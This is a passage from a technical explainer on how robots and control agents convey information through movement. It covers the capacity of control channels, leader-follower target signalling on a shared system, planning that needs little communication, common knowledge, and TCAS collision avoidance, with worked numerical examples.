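Chen and Gunduz calculate how much information a controller can send in this way when both it and the observer see the position exactly. At every step, the position x becomes A·x + B·u plus random noise, where u is the controller's push and Ψ is the variance of the noise. The step costs F·x² + G·u², so the controller has to stay near zero without pushing too hard. Let J\* be the lowest average cost without signalling and V the extra cost that the controller is willing to accept. The capacity in bits per step is then

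C(V) = ½ log₂(1 + V ÷ (J\* + G·Ψ/B²))

The controller reaches this limit by calculating the best push for the task and adding a small signal to it. The observer knows the control rule, so it can work out where the normal push would have taken the object and subtract that from where the object went. The difference is the signal plus noise, as on an ordinary radio channel. An engineer can therefore leave an existing controller unchanged and design the code separately.

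Suppose A, B, F, G and Ψ are all 1. J\* is then about 1.618, and the best push without signalling is −0.618 times the position. If the controller accepts 10% extra cost, V is 0.162 and the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 0.162 ÷ 2.618), or about 0.043 bits per step.

| Extra cost | Bits per step | Steps per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.043 | 23 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 5 |
| 100% | 0.35 | 3 |
| 485% | 1.00 | 1 |

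Conveying information takes much more effort here than on the wheel, where the observer can clearly see which way the pointer moved. Here, a small push is hard to tell apart from the noise.

Reducing the noise wouldn't change the table. Signals would be easier to detect, but J\* would fall by the same factor, so an extra 10% of J\* would allow only a smaller signal. The formula also limits every system of this kind with one position and one push. Even if pushing adds no cost (G = 0), 10% extra cost allows at most 0.069 bits per step, and doubling the cost allows at most half a bit. Machines that can move in several independent directions can send more, because the bits from each direction add up. Chen and Gunduz's general formula allocates the extra cost to the directions where signals add the least cost relative to the noise.

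If the controller and the observer both have a blurred view, the exact capacity is unknown. Chen and Gunduz give only a lower bound, which a controller can reach by adding a random-looking signal to a linear rule. Designing the control rule and the signal separately is also no longer always best.

### What the limits assume

Capacity is the highest rate achievable with long messages, but most intents are short. In the example with 10% extra cost, a controller might send a single bit by adding either an agreed pattern of small pushes or its mirror image. The observer would still be wrong 12% of the time after 23 steps, and it would take 88 steps to reduce this to 1%. A better-designed code could improve on this somewhat, but an agent that needs to send one bit quickly can't rely on a rate of one bit in 23 steps. Long codes also add delay. Bob can't use what Alice tells him until the next block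 begins, and the task may be over by then.

The observer also has to know how the mover behaves when it isn't signalling. In the same example, an observer that knows the control rule expects the position to shrink to 0.38 times its last value at each step. If it thought the figure was 0.5, its errors would be equivalent to increasing the noise variance by less than 2%. If it didn't realise that the mover was steering towards zero, the equivalent increase would be almost 50%. A partner that has just picked up a heavy load may cause such errors without signalling.

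Motors also limit how fast a robot can send information by moving. *Exploiting Information Content in Relative Motion* (Raghunathan and Baillieul, 2009) points out that the systems that drive robots can usually respond only some tens of times per second. At 20 steps per second, 0.043 bits per step is less than one bit per second. At that rate, a robot needs a few seconds to tell its partner which of four doors to open, provided the message is part of a long stream. This is far too slow for sending a map or a camera image.

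Raghunathan and Baillieul designed a code for two wheeled robots. One drives straight while the other weaves in and out beside it, and the number of weaves per metre is the message. The weaving robot's wheels limit how sharply it can turn, and so how often it can weave. By the researchers' formula, a robot with wheels 10 centimetres apart that weaves 5 centimetres to either side can make at most three full weaves per metre. If it chooses between one, two and three weaves, it sends log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per metre.

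Without any agreed code, an agent walking straight towards one of two goals can also convey most of a bit within a few metres, and a legible path does so sooner. But this works only because the agent is going to the place it wants to convey. The codes in this section can convey anything, from a picture to the position of a target that a leader wants its follower's help to reach, as long as both agents have the same code in advance.

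The robots also need a way to signal that a message is about to start, and Raghunathan and Baillieul propose using movement for this too. The robot with a message drives up to its partner and keeps a constant distance and direction from it. If this goes on for long enough, the partner treats it as a sign that a message is coming and drives in a straight line so that it can read the sender's weaves.

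## Telling a partner the target while steering a shared system

Two agents with an agreed code can send any message through movement, but often a partner only needs to know the target. Chen and Gündüz (2026), in *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel*, study two agents that push the same system and see its exact state at every step. Only the leader (the mover) knows the target state they have to bring the system to, and the agents have no separate channel for messages. The follower (the observer) has to learn the target from the system's movement, which its own pushes also affect.

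Suppose the system is a trolley on a rail, with distances in metres. At each step, it moves by the sum of the leader's push, the follower's push and a random jolt, typically about 30 centimetres (variance 0.1). A push of 1 moves the trolley one metre. The trolley starts at 0, and the target's position is random, with mean 0 and variance 5. The team's penalty at each step is the squared distance to the target plus the square of each push. If both agents knew the target, each would do best to push by 0.366 times the remaining distance.

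### One round

At the start of a round, both agents work out the pushes they would make if the follower's current estimate were the true target. The follower makes its push, and the leader makes its own plus a small signal proportional to the difference between the true target and the follower's estimate.

Once the trolley has moved, both agents subtract the movement they expected from the movement they saw. This leaves the signal plus the jolt. The follower scales the result and adds it to its estimate. The leader saw the same movement and knows the same rule, so it can calculate the follower's new estimate exactly. It sends the remaining error in the next round.

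Let S be the power of the signal (its variance), Σ the variance of the follower's error and W the variance of the jolts. The two rules are then

signal = √(S ÷ Σ) · remaining error

correction = √(S · Σ) ÷ (S + W) · (movement seen − movement expected)

The table follows three rounds with S = 0.2, a target at 3 metres, and jolts of −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1.

| Round | Remaining error | Signal | Movement expected | Movement seen | Difference | New estimate |
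|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.68 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 2.77 |

The trolley is now at 2.52 metres, so the team covered most of the distance while the follower was still learning where to go.

Each round divides the variance of the follower's error by 1 + S ÷ W = 1 + 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 3, so the variance falls from 5 to 1.67, then 0.56, then 0.19. To signal the remaining error, the leader multiplies it by a larger number each round (0.2, then 0.35, then 0.6). With a fixed multiplier, the signal would shrink with the error and become too small to distinguish from the jolts.

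Peter Elias proposed the method in 1956 for noisy channels whose sender can see what the receiver got. No code with the same signal power could leave a smaller average squared error. The leader therefore doesn't need the long blocks that codes for data require, and the follower can use what it has learned at the next step.

### Why the leader steers by the follower's estimate

In the second round, the leader knows that the target is at 3 metres but aims its ordinary push at 1.33 metres so that the follower can calculate that push and subtract it. If the leader aimed at the true target, its push would also include 0.366 times the follower's error, which the follower couldn't predict.

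This extra part would itself reveal the target. Chen and Gündüz say the follower could still estimate the target from the mixture, but the formula for its error would be much more complicated. The leader would also be able to adjust only the added signal, not the part that came from steering. They add that it isn't clear whether aiming at the true target would be better for control. Their choice makes the problem easier to solve, but they don't prove that it gives the lowest cost.

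Chen and Gunduz's 2025 work doesn't settle this either, because it assumes that the message has nothing to do with the task, and here the message is the target. Under that assumption, they found it best to add an independent signal to the normal push.

In the trolley example, ordinary steering can reveal a lot about the target. If the leader aims at the true target without adding a signal, and the follower interprets the pushes correctly, the variance of the follower's error falls from 5 to 0.65, 0.35 and then 0.24 over three rounds. This is faster than the scheme with S = 0.2 for the first two rounds, but slower from the third, because the leader does not amplify the error as it shrinks.

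### When the follower's error goes to zero

Chen and Gündüz prove that the error shrinks in the same way when the target has several coordinates, as long as the leader can push the system in every direction by itself. After t rounds, the variances of the follower's errors add up to at most

initial total ÷ (1 + σψ)^t

Here σ is the lowest signal power the leader ever uses in any direction, and ψ is the lowest value of H, which measures how strongly a signal in a given direction moves the system compared with the noise. For the trolley, σψ is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the formula again gives a third per round.

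The theorem requires the signal power to stay above some fixed level. But a leader that keeps signalling at full power keeps disturbing the system after the follower has learned the target, so the power should fade. Chen and Gündüz also state a looser condition, that the power is positive at every step, but this isn't enough. If the leader on the trolley started with a power of 0.2 and halved it every round, the variance of the follower's error would never fall below 0.35. The power can fade to zero without this problem if it fades slowly enough. With powers of 0.2, 0.2 ÷ 2, 0.2 ÷ 3 and so on, the variance falls to 0.08 after ten rounds and continues towards zero.

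A leader that can push in only some directions has fewer signals than the target has coordinates, so it signals the coordinates in turn. If it can push a load forwards but not sideways, a forward push might convey the forward error in one round and the sideways error in the next. By a second theorem, each full cycle reduces the total variance to at most (1 + σπ) ÷ (1 + 2σπ) of its previous value, where π plays the same role as ψ. This bound is conservative. For the trolley, which has only one coordinate, it would be three fifths, while the true figure is one third.

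Taking turns also makes the scheme depend more on convention. A follower could guess that a forward push means a target further ahead, but not that a forward push in every second round means a target to the left.

### How strong the signal should be

A stronger signal informs the follower sooner but disturbs the system more. Chen and Gunduz give the exact cost of an independent signal as the effort of the push plus the cost of dealing with the displacement afterwards. For the trolley, these are 1 and 1.37 per unit of signal power, so a signal of power 0.2 adds 0.47 to the cost of each step.

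Here the signal isn't independent of the task, because it pushes the trolley towards the true target. This partly makes up for both agents steering by a wrong estimate. Compared with a team in which both agents know the target, each step costs an extra

Σ − 2.73 · √(S · Σ) + 2.37 · S

The first term is the cost of steering by the wrong estimate, the second is how much the signal helps, and the third is the disturbance. The table gives the total of this extra cost over ten steps for several kinds of leader. A team that knew the target from the start would have a total cost of about 8.2, including a penalty for any distance left at the end.

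| What the leader does | Variance of follower's error after 3 steps | Extra cost over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Signals with a power of 0.05 | 1.48 | 9.5 |
| Signals with a power of 0.2 | 0.19 | 5.8 |
| Signals with a power of 0.8 | 0.01 | 16.4 |
| Signals 0.58 times the remaining error | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| Aims at the true target, adds no signal | 0.24 | 2.2 |
| Works alone while the follower does nothing | 5.00 | 1.5 |

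Of the constant signals, the medium-strength one works best. The weak signal leaves the follower misinformed for too long, and the strong one keeps jerking the trolley around long after the follower knows where to go. A signal that starts strong and fades as the error shrinks works much better than any constant signal.

The leader would also choose 0.58 if it anticipated the follower's mistaken push and cared only about moving the trolley, not about what the follower learned. Such a push is only a cue under the definitions of cue and signal used so far. Pushing harder to inform the follower reduces the cost by about 1% at most in this example. The gain is probably larger when the leader can't reach the target alone, because the leader then needs the follower to have the right estimate.

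### Two experiments

Chen and Gündüz tested the scheme in simulation on two systems with four coordinates each. Both systems are unstable, so their states grow without limit if nobody controls them. The noise had a variance of 0.1 in each coordinate, and the follower's initial belief about the target had a variance of 5 in each coordinate. They tried three randomly chosen targets per system and averaged the results over 50 runs.

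In the first experiment, the leader could control all four coordinates and reach the target alone. In one comparison team, the leader explicitly told the follower the exact target at the start, which gave the lowest cost any team could achieve. In the other, the follower did nothing, and the cost was typically more than twice as high. The implicit scheme came close to the cost of explicit communication when the researchers optimised the signal power. It still did well with a simple rule that started the power at 1 in each direction and reduced it by 12% per step.

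The simple rule informed the follower faster. By the scheme's formulas, the follower's total variance should have fallen from 20 to about 2.3 after one signal and 0.6 after two. But the system approached the target more slowly than with the optimised power, because the strong early signals disturbed it.

In the second experiment, each agent had only two inputs, and the leader couldn't reach the target alone. Without communication, the follower steered towards the origin, and the team never reached the target. The implicit scheme got the team there, with performance close to that of explicit communication. The researchers chose the signal power with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method, but the simple rule did almost as well.

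In both experiments, the team without communication had a follower that learned nothing from the leader's movement. Neither experiment tested a follower that watched a leader steer normally towards the true target. The results show that a team can do almost as well through movement as with messages, but not how much of the gain comes from the added signal. The trolley example suggests that the missing result would be hard to guess, because a leader that aimed at the true target and ignored the follower's mistakes did worse there than one that worked alone.

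### What the scheme assumes

Both agents must know in advance which of them is the leader and how the scheme works, including the control rule, the signal power for each round and how uncertain the follower is at the start. Fixed roles are enough because only the leader has information to convey. If each agent held part of the answer, they might have to take turns leading. The follower also has to trust the signal, which is reasonable as long as both agents are minimising the same cost function. A designer who programs both robots can arrange all of this, but the two assumptions about the physical system are harder to satisfy.

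One assumption is that both agents know exactly how the system responds to a push, and that the response is linear. Friction, slipping feet and loads of unknown weight all break this assumption. For example, if the rail slopes so that the trolley rolls an extra 10 centimetres per step, and neither agent's model includes the slope, the follower mistakes the roll for part of the signal. The leader can calculate the resulting error and correct it, so the follower's estimate still approaches the target. But with a constant signal power of 0.2, the leader pushes against the slope by an average of 27 centimetres per step to keep the estimate right, and the trolley settles 24 centimetres short of the target. If both agents had known the target, the trolley would have settled 14 centimetres past it.

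The other assumption, that both agents observe the state without noise, is the most likely to fail in real robots. If the follower's camera overstates the first movement by 10 centimetres, the follower's estimate of the target shifts by 33 centimetres. The leader saw the movement correctly, so it has no sign of the error and doesn't correct for it in its next signal.

This is a known weakness of repeatedly sending the remaining error. Ben-Yishai and Shayevitz (2014), in *The Gaussian Channel with Noisy Feedback*, write that such schemes fail if there is any noise, however small, in the sender's view of what the receiver got. They are describing data transmission with almost no errors. Two agents that only need to agree on a target to within half a metre may be able to tolerate a little noise. Their remedy is for the receiver to send its estimate back. When the return channel's signal-to-noise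 ratio was 100 times the forward channel's, this scheme took 19 rounds and needed only about 20% more signal power than the theoretical minimum. The follower on the trolley has no such return channel, although its pushes depend on its estimate.

The problem is easier if both agents see the same noisy measurements, for example from one shared sensor, because the leader can then still calculate what the follower believes. *Communication over LQG Control Systems* (Rips and Sabag, 2025) derives an upper limit on how much information a controller can send in this case, and gives the example of a swarm whose members infer targets from their leader's trajectory. *Integrated Control and Communication in LQG Systems* (Jahangiri and Talebi, 2025) proves that this limit is the exact capacity. In its example, a controller can keep sending information while its average control cost stays arbitrarily close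 to the minimum. However, the average is taken over an unlimited run, and nobody has yet found an explicit code for such systems in general.

The capacity is still unknown when the agents' noisy measurements differ. Chen and Gündüz list this case as future work, partly because the leader would no longer know what the follower had received. Nobody seems to have published a reply to their scheme or a direct extension of it.

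### Robots that share a load

Robots that move objects together often see much less than the scheme requires. In *CoLF* (2026), two four-legged robots push an object to a landmark. To estimate its partner's position reliably from camera images, each robot would normally have to control where it looked while it pushed. The researchers avoided this problem by giving each robot the other's relative position. *PAINT* (2026) describes a legged robot that helps a partner carry a load without tracking the load's position or using an external force sensor. The robot uses the sensors in its own joints to infer where its partner wants to go.

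Followers can also send information to a leader through a shared load. In Kashiri, Mohan and Yazıcıoğlu (2026), *Communication-Free Obstacle Localization from Aggregate Wrench Measurements in Leader-Follower Cooperative Transport*, the followers sense obstacles that the leader can't. Each follower resists only movement towards a nearby obstacle, and resists more the closer the obstacle is. The leader feels the combined force and turning effect of all the followers, so it can't tell from a single reading which followers are resisting or why. It therefore moves the load back and forth by a few millimetres in different directions and looks for directions where the response changes abruptly. From each change it can calculate where one obstacle is and which follower sensed it.

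They prove that this works exactly if the load stays in one position during the measurements. But the load has to move for the leader to measure anything, and in simulation these small deviations caused many errors. In 30 random scenes, the leader found only 54 of 147 pairs of obstacle and follower, with three false alarms. When the researchers made the test movements shorter and the leader's control stiffer, it found up to 140. At that setting, each half of a test movement would last 0.2 microseconds, far too short for any real robot.

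## When movement is enough and when messages are needed

A designer choosing between movement and messages should first check whether the agents need to exchange any information. In one of Chen and Gündüz's steering experiments, the leader could reach the target alone, but in the other, its partner also needed to know the target. Many tasks fall between these two cases, and a designer can often change the plan so that the agents depend on each other less.

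### Plans that need little exchange

*Planning Not to Talk* (Karabag, Neary and Topcu, 2022) studies robots that normally share their positions by radio and choose their actions together, but may lose the link. The robots can't see each other. When the link fails, each one simulates its partner, using the plan they agreed on and the last position it received. It chooses a joint action for itself and the simulated partner, then carries out its own part. If the link returns, the robots exchange their real positions and go back to choosing actions together.

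This works well if the robots' paths hardly depend on each other. *Total correlation*, C, measures that dependence:

C = H(path of robot 1) + H(path of robot 2) − H(both paths together)

H is entropy, and C is zero if the paths are independent. For two robots, total correlation is the same as mutual information. The units here are nats, which use natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.69 nats). Karabag and colleagues prove that

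success without communication ≥ v − √(1 − e^(−C))

where v is the probability of success with a working link. If v is 0.95 and C is 0.01, the team is sure to succeed at least 0.95 − 0.10 = 85% of the time without the link. If C is 0.1, the guarantee falls to 0.95 − 0.31 = 64%. Because of the square root, even a slight dependence weakens the guarantee a lot. To promise a loss of at most one percentage point, a designer would have to reduce C to 0.0001. A real team may do much better than the guarantee.

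If the link fails at random in a fraction q of the steps, qC replaces C in the formula. A team with C = 0.1 whose link fails in a tenth of the steps therefore has the same 85% guarantee as a team with C = 0.01 and no link.

In the experiment, two robots had to reach their targets through either of two valleys without coming too close to each other. The lower valley was shorter, but the robots had to take turns in it. The upper valley ran beside a lake that a robot might fall into. Each move went wrong 5% of the time. A plan that assumed a working communication link sent both robots through the lower valley. It succeeded 99% of the time with the link and 82% without it. The plan that minimised dependence between the robots sent them through different valleys and succeeded 97% of the time in both cases.

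If the link either works for a whole mission or fails for a whole mission, the first plan is better only when the link works in more than 88% of missions. (The paper gives two figures for how much the second plan reduced total correlation. The abstract puts it at a fifth of the first plan's value, and the account of the experiment at about a thousandth.)

Some dependence between the robots' paths comes from arbitrary choices, and a designer can remove it. If the robots toss a shared coin to decide who takes which valley, their paths share 1 bit, and without the link they would end up in the same valley half the time. Assigning the valleys in advance solves this. Other dependence comes from the task. If only the leader can find out which of four doors is safe, and the follower has to go to the same door, their paths must share 2 bits that no advance plan can supply.

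Sight can also replace some messages. The valley robots used their radio mainly to report where they were, and a robot that could see its partner waiting at the entrance wouldn't need that report. But the guarantee doesn't cover two robots carrying a table, because it assumes that neither robot's actions affect how the other moves.

When a team can communicate a little, the plan with the lowest total correlation isn't always the best. In *Synthesis of Communication Policies for Multi-Agent Systems Robust to Communication Restrictions*, Soudijani and Dimitrova (2025) simulated three robots crossing an intersection. Every robot always knew roughly where the others were, but only two at a time could share their exact positions. The plan with the lowest total correlation, 0.591, broke this rule because it required all three to coordinate at the second step. Another plan had a higher total correlation,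 0.693, but never needed more than two robots to communicate at once, and with that communication it succeeded every time.

Soudijani and Dimitrova's measure counts only the dependence that the permitted conversations don't cover. When no robot may talk, it equals total correlation, so their criticism doesn't affect two agents that have no link. The criticism matters for larger teams, where the question is who needs to talk to whom. Even with the better measure, it isn't always possible to find a plan that fits. At a crowded intersection with less predictable movement, no plan could both keep to the limit and reach the best possible success rate of 95.8%, though one that aimed for 92% could keep to the limit.

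### Six conditions for relying on movement

If the task requires the agents to exchange information, six conditions determine whether movement can convey it. Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, an observer with a poor view may still understand the movement if it has plenty of time.

Movement suits tasks with few possible intents, because every extra bit makes the movement longer. Suppose a mover has to direct its partner to one of 1,024 shelves, which takes 10 bits. If each two-step detour can stand for any of four directions, it carries 2 bits, so the mover needs five detours, or ten steps. If the partner misreads 5% of detours, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. A 10-bit radio message takes hardly longer to send than a 2-bit one.

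The observer needs enough time to act after it has understood the movement. In the earlier example with two goals, a mover that walks straight at half a metre per second arrives after about 8 seconds. If the door at its goal takes 6 seconds to open, the observer has to choose a door by the time the mover has walked 1.1 metres. At that point it can be only 71% sure which goal is right. With a message, it could have known the goal before the mover set off.

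To signal, a mover needs room for a detour. Under Chen and Gunduz's formula, a controller that accepts no loss of performance can't send anything. A mover with several equally good ways of doing its job is an exception, since it can signal by choosing among them. Tight spaces also limit signaling. In a passage only one robot wide, a robot can slow down or stop but can't swing to one side, and its partner may mistake a stop for a fault. Cues don't require a detour, so an observer may still learn something from a mover that has no room to signal.

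Movement works as a signal only if the observer can see it clearly and the mover knows what the observer can see. If the observer looks the mover's way only half the time and the mover can't tell when, the mover will waste half the detours it makes to signal.

The agents also need a shared model or code. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of teams of language models, warns that agents without accurate ways to interpret each other's behaviour may misjudge it or read too much into it. The tests with separately trained agents showed that unfamiliar partners often fail for this reason. Messages need a shared code too, but companies can agree on one more easily. Cars already have standard messages with fields for position, speed and heading, but no comparable standard defines what a half-metre swerve means.

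Finally, the agents' interests have to be compatible, or the mover may gain by misleading its partner. The driving survey by Hu and colleagues describes merges and intersections where every vehicle protects its own progress and all end up worse off. Movement can be more trustworthy than a message in such cases, because a car loses some time by braking but none by promising to yield. But a driver can also bluff by speeding up and hoping that the other car will brake.

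### Why acknowledgements never settle the matter

If these conditions fail, the agents probably need messages. But messages can be lost on an unreliable link, and computer scientists illustrate the difficulty this causes with the *coordinated-attack problem*. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two generals camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may be captured on the way.

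General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A won't attack yet. General B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives, but B doesn't know that it did. B knows that A won't attack without it, so B needs an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement, and so on. Even if every message arrives, the generals never reach a point where both can safely attack.

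The proof assumes that some number of delivered messages is enough and takes the smallest such number. The general who sends the last message has to attack without knowing whether it will arrive. Since the generals only attack together, the other one must attack even if it doesn't arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number that would be enough. The number can't be zero either, because B would never have heard of the plan.

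The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level to this chain. Halpern and Moses prove that agents can't gain common knowledge through communication that might fail.

Most tasks don't require so much certainty. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) uses a weaker condition called *common p-belief*. Both agents believe the fact with at least probability p, both believe with at least probability p that both believe it, and so on. The payoffs determine how high p has to be.

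In one game, a butcher and a baker can each earn 1 by working alone. If they make hot dogs together on a day when the price is high, each earns 1.1, but anyone who tries it without the other earns nothing. Working together is worth the risk if the probability that the partner joins in is above 1 / 1.1, or about 91%. Suppose the baker learns that the price is high, sends a message over a link that loses 5% of messages, and goes ahead. The butcher joins in if the message arrives, so the baker earns 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045 on average, slightly more than by working alone. If the link lost 10%, the average would be 0.99, and the baker would do better alone. A fairly good link is therefore enough for the bakery, but not for the two generals in the coordinated attack problem, who must be certain of each other before they attack and cannot be if messages might be lost.

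### When a jointly seen movement does better

An agent can make a public announcement by moving where both agents can see the result. Halpern and Moses use a puzzle about muddy children to show why it matters that an announcement is public. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both already know, then keeps asking whether either can prove that they are muddy. When neither can answer the first time, each realises that the other must also see a muddy forehead, so both can answer the second time. If the father had told each child privately, neither could have worked it out, because neither would have known what the other had heard.

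In Chen and Gündüz's shared steering scheme, both agents see every movement, so the leader knows what the follower has learned and needs no acknowledgement. The sender of a radio message has to wait for a reply to find this out.

But the advantage comes from the shared view, so it disappears if either agent might miss the movement. The proof about the generals doesn't depend on what carries the message. Two robots in fog that signal by swerving have the same problem, because the mover can't be sure that its partner saw the swerve, and the partner can't be sure that the mover saw its response.

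Timing causes a subtler problem. Under the traditional definition, common knowledge has to arise for both parties at exactly the same moment. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) point out in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that two people who shake hands and look each other in the eye therefore don't gain common knowledge of their deal, because their brains take slightly different, uncertain amounts of time to process what they see. Two cameras with variable delays would have the same problem.

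A proposed looser definition of common knowledge ties each agent's knowledge to an event instead of a moment. When the mover moves, it knows that the observer will know about the movement on seeing it, and so on. This kind of common knowledge can arise however long the delay is, provided that neither event ever happens without the other. The definition therefore works for uncertain delays but not for missed movements. It also applies to messages. If a messenger is certain to arrive within two hours and the generals have enough time to prepare, they can attack together.

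People seem to respond to the difference between public and private information. Krafft and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Thomas and colleagues in which people played the butcher and baker game. Players chose to work together most often when a loudspeaker had announced the price, and least often when a messenger had told only them. Results were similar in the two intermediate cases, where the messenger had told both players but one didn't fully know what the other knew. Krafft and colleagues compared four models and found that their model based on common p-belief reproduced this pattern best, but they had little data and call the result only suggestive.

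### How messages compare in practice

Implicit methods often perform worse than explicit ones, according to Wittner's survey of multi-agent reinforcement learning. This is usually because the same action has to advance the task and inform the partner, so it may not be ideal for either purpose. The gap was fairly small in the maze, the shared steering and some versions of the table task.

Most of the methods in Wittner's survey assume that every message arrives instantly and without errors. Researchers also rarely report how much bandwidth, memory or computing time a method takes. Comparisons made under these assumptions probably favour messages over movement.

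*Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which vehicles sent each other messages to get through a road junction. With unlimited communication, the vehicles nearly always succeeded. Limiting bandwidth lowered performance by about 10% to 30%, and an attacker who corrupted the messages lowered it by about 60%. These results show that messages are fragile, but they don't show that movement is more reliable, because the simulation didn't test a movement-only team under equivalent problems, such as fog or a decoy vehicle.

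Real cars face all of these problems. Hu and colleagues list dense traffic, lost packets, errors in vehicles' estimates of their own positions, out-of-date messages and malicious ones. The content of a message also matters. The basic safety messages that cars broadcast give position, speed and heading. A nearby car can see most of this for itself, so these messages help mainly when something blocks its view. A message that gives a car's planned path is more useful, because movement reveals a plan only as the car carries it out. But the receiving car benefits only if its planner uses the message.

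Some machines can't use radio. Wu and colleagues mention medical nano-robots, which are too small and have too little energy for it. These robots would probably signal with molecules rather than movement.

### Aircraft on a collision course

Airliners use messages for a decision that movement would reveal too slowly. Their collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, requests altitudes from the radio transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. If it detects a threat, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest.

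When both aircraft have the system, they face the same problem as the two robots in the corridor, because they will stay on a collision course if both climb. The system that chooses first sends the other a message ruling out that direction, and repeats it every second while the threat lasts. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. Every address is unique, so exactly one aircraft reverses.

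If the other aircraft has a transponder but no collision-avoidance system, TCAS chooses a direction by itself. It then follows the other aircraft's altitude and can reverse its advice if the other pilot moves the same way. This is coordination through movement, even though a radio reports the movement. It is slow because a pilot who starts to climb at a normal rate for such an emergency needs about 5 seconds to gain the first 30 metres, and some transponders report altitude only in steps of that size. Together with the few seconds the pilot takes to react, this uses up much of the available time. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so the pilots have to look out of the window. By convention, two aircraft that meet head-on both turn right.

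Messages can also conflict. In July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems coordinated correctly, instructing the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. But an air traffic controller who didn't know this had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they followed the controller. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The crews had no common rule about which instruction took priority. Pilots now have to follow the collision-avoidance system when it conflicts with the controller's instructions.

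### Teams that use both

Two agents with a communication link can use both movement and messages. Wu and colleagues note that implicit communication can add to an explicit channel as well as replace it. For example, each of Soudijani and Dimitrova's robots knows roughly where the others are, which it could often find out by watching, and the robots save their limited messages for exact positions. Hu and colleagues argue that a vehicle should also be able to plan by itself in case the data it receives are out of date.

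Movement can help an agent check a message. Suppose a car announces that it will yield, and 95% of such announcements are true, so the odds that it will yield are 19 to 1. The car then doesn't slow down, which is four times as likely for a car that isn't going to yield as for one that is. The odds fall to 19 to 4, a probability of 83%. If only 70% of announcements were true, the probability would fall to 37%, and the observer should prepare for the car to keep going.

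A team can also train with messages and do without them later. Wittner describes a method by Li, Xu and colleagues in which agents first learn to cooperate using messages, and the researchers then gradually remove them. The final team performs about as well as one that still has messages, provided the agents' trajectories aren't completely independent. This condition makes sense because an agent can't learn anything from a partner whose movements never affect what it sees.

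Lee and colleagues have another method that uses messages only in training. Each agent learns to reconstruct, from its own observations, the message it would have received and some facts about the world that it can't see directly. The team then acts without messages. This works only to the extent that an agent's observations contain the information in some form. If a partner knows which of four doors is safe and does nothing to show it, training can't enable the agent to work out which door it is. Lee and colleagues also built a version that keeps its messages when acting, so a designer can use the same method whether or not the agents can communicate while acting.

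### A cost comparison

Suppose a misunderstanding wastes 20 steps, and the mover can prevent it with a two-step detour that its partner misreads 5% of the time. The detour then adds 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 3 steps on average. Sending a message takes no steps, but every lost message causes a misunderstanding, so if the link loses a fraction q of messages, messaging adds 20q steps on average. The detour is therefore better when the link loses more than 15% of messages.

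The mover may be able to repeat the message. If the link loses 30% of messages at random, it will lose all three copies of a message only 2.7% of the time, which reduces the average number of extra steps from 6 to about 0.5. But repeating doesn't help if the link is down for the whole exchange, for example because of jamming or a hill in the way.

For such outages, the mover could send a message, wait one step for a reply, and make the detour if none comes. Waiting always adds one step, and the detour adds an average of 3 steps when the link is down. The table compares this plan with the other two.

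| Chance that the link is down | Message alone | Detour alone | Message, then detour if no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 steps | 3.00 steps | 1.15 steps |
| 15% | 3.00 steps | 3.00 steps | 1.45 steps |
| 30% | 6.00 steps | 3.00 steps | 1.90 steps |
| 60% | 12.00 steps | 3.00 steps | 2.80 steps |
| 100% | 20.00 steps | 3.00 steps | 4.00 steps |

Sending only the message is most efficient if the link is down less than about 6% of the time, and taking only the detour is most efficient if the link is down more than two thirds of the time. In between, the mover should try the message first and take the detour if the message fails.

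These thresholds depend on how well the partner understands the detour. If an unfamiliar partner misreads half of all detours, each one adds 12 steps on average, and a message alone is better than a detour alone as long as the link loses fewer than 60% of messages. If the partner would guess correctly nine times out of ten without any signal, doing nothing adds only 2 steps on average, which is less than the detour adds. A free message is worth sending even over a very poor link, because if it gets lost, the partner guesses as it would have done anyway.
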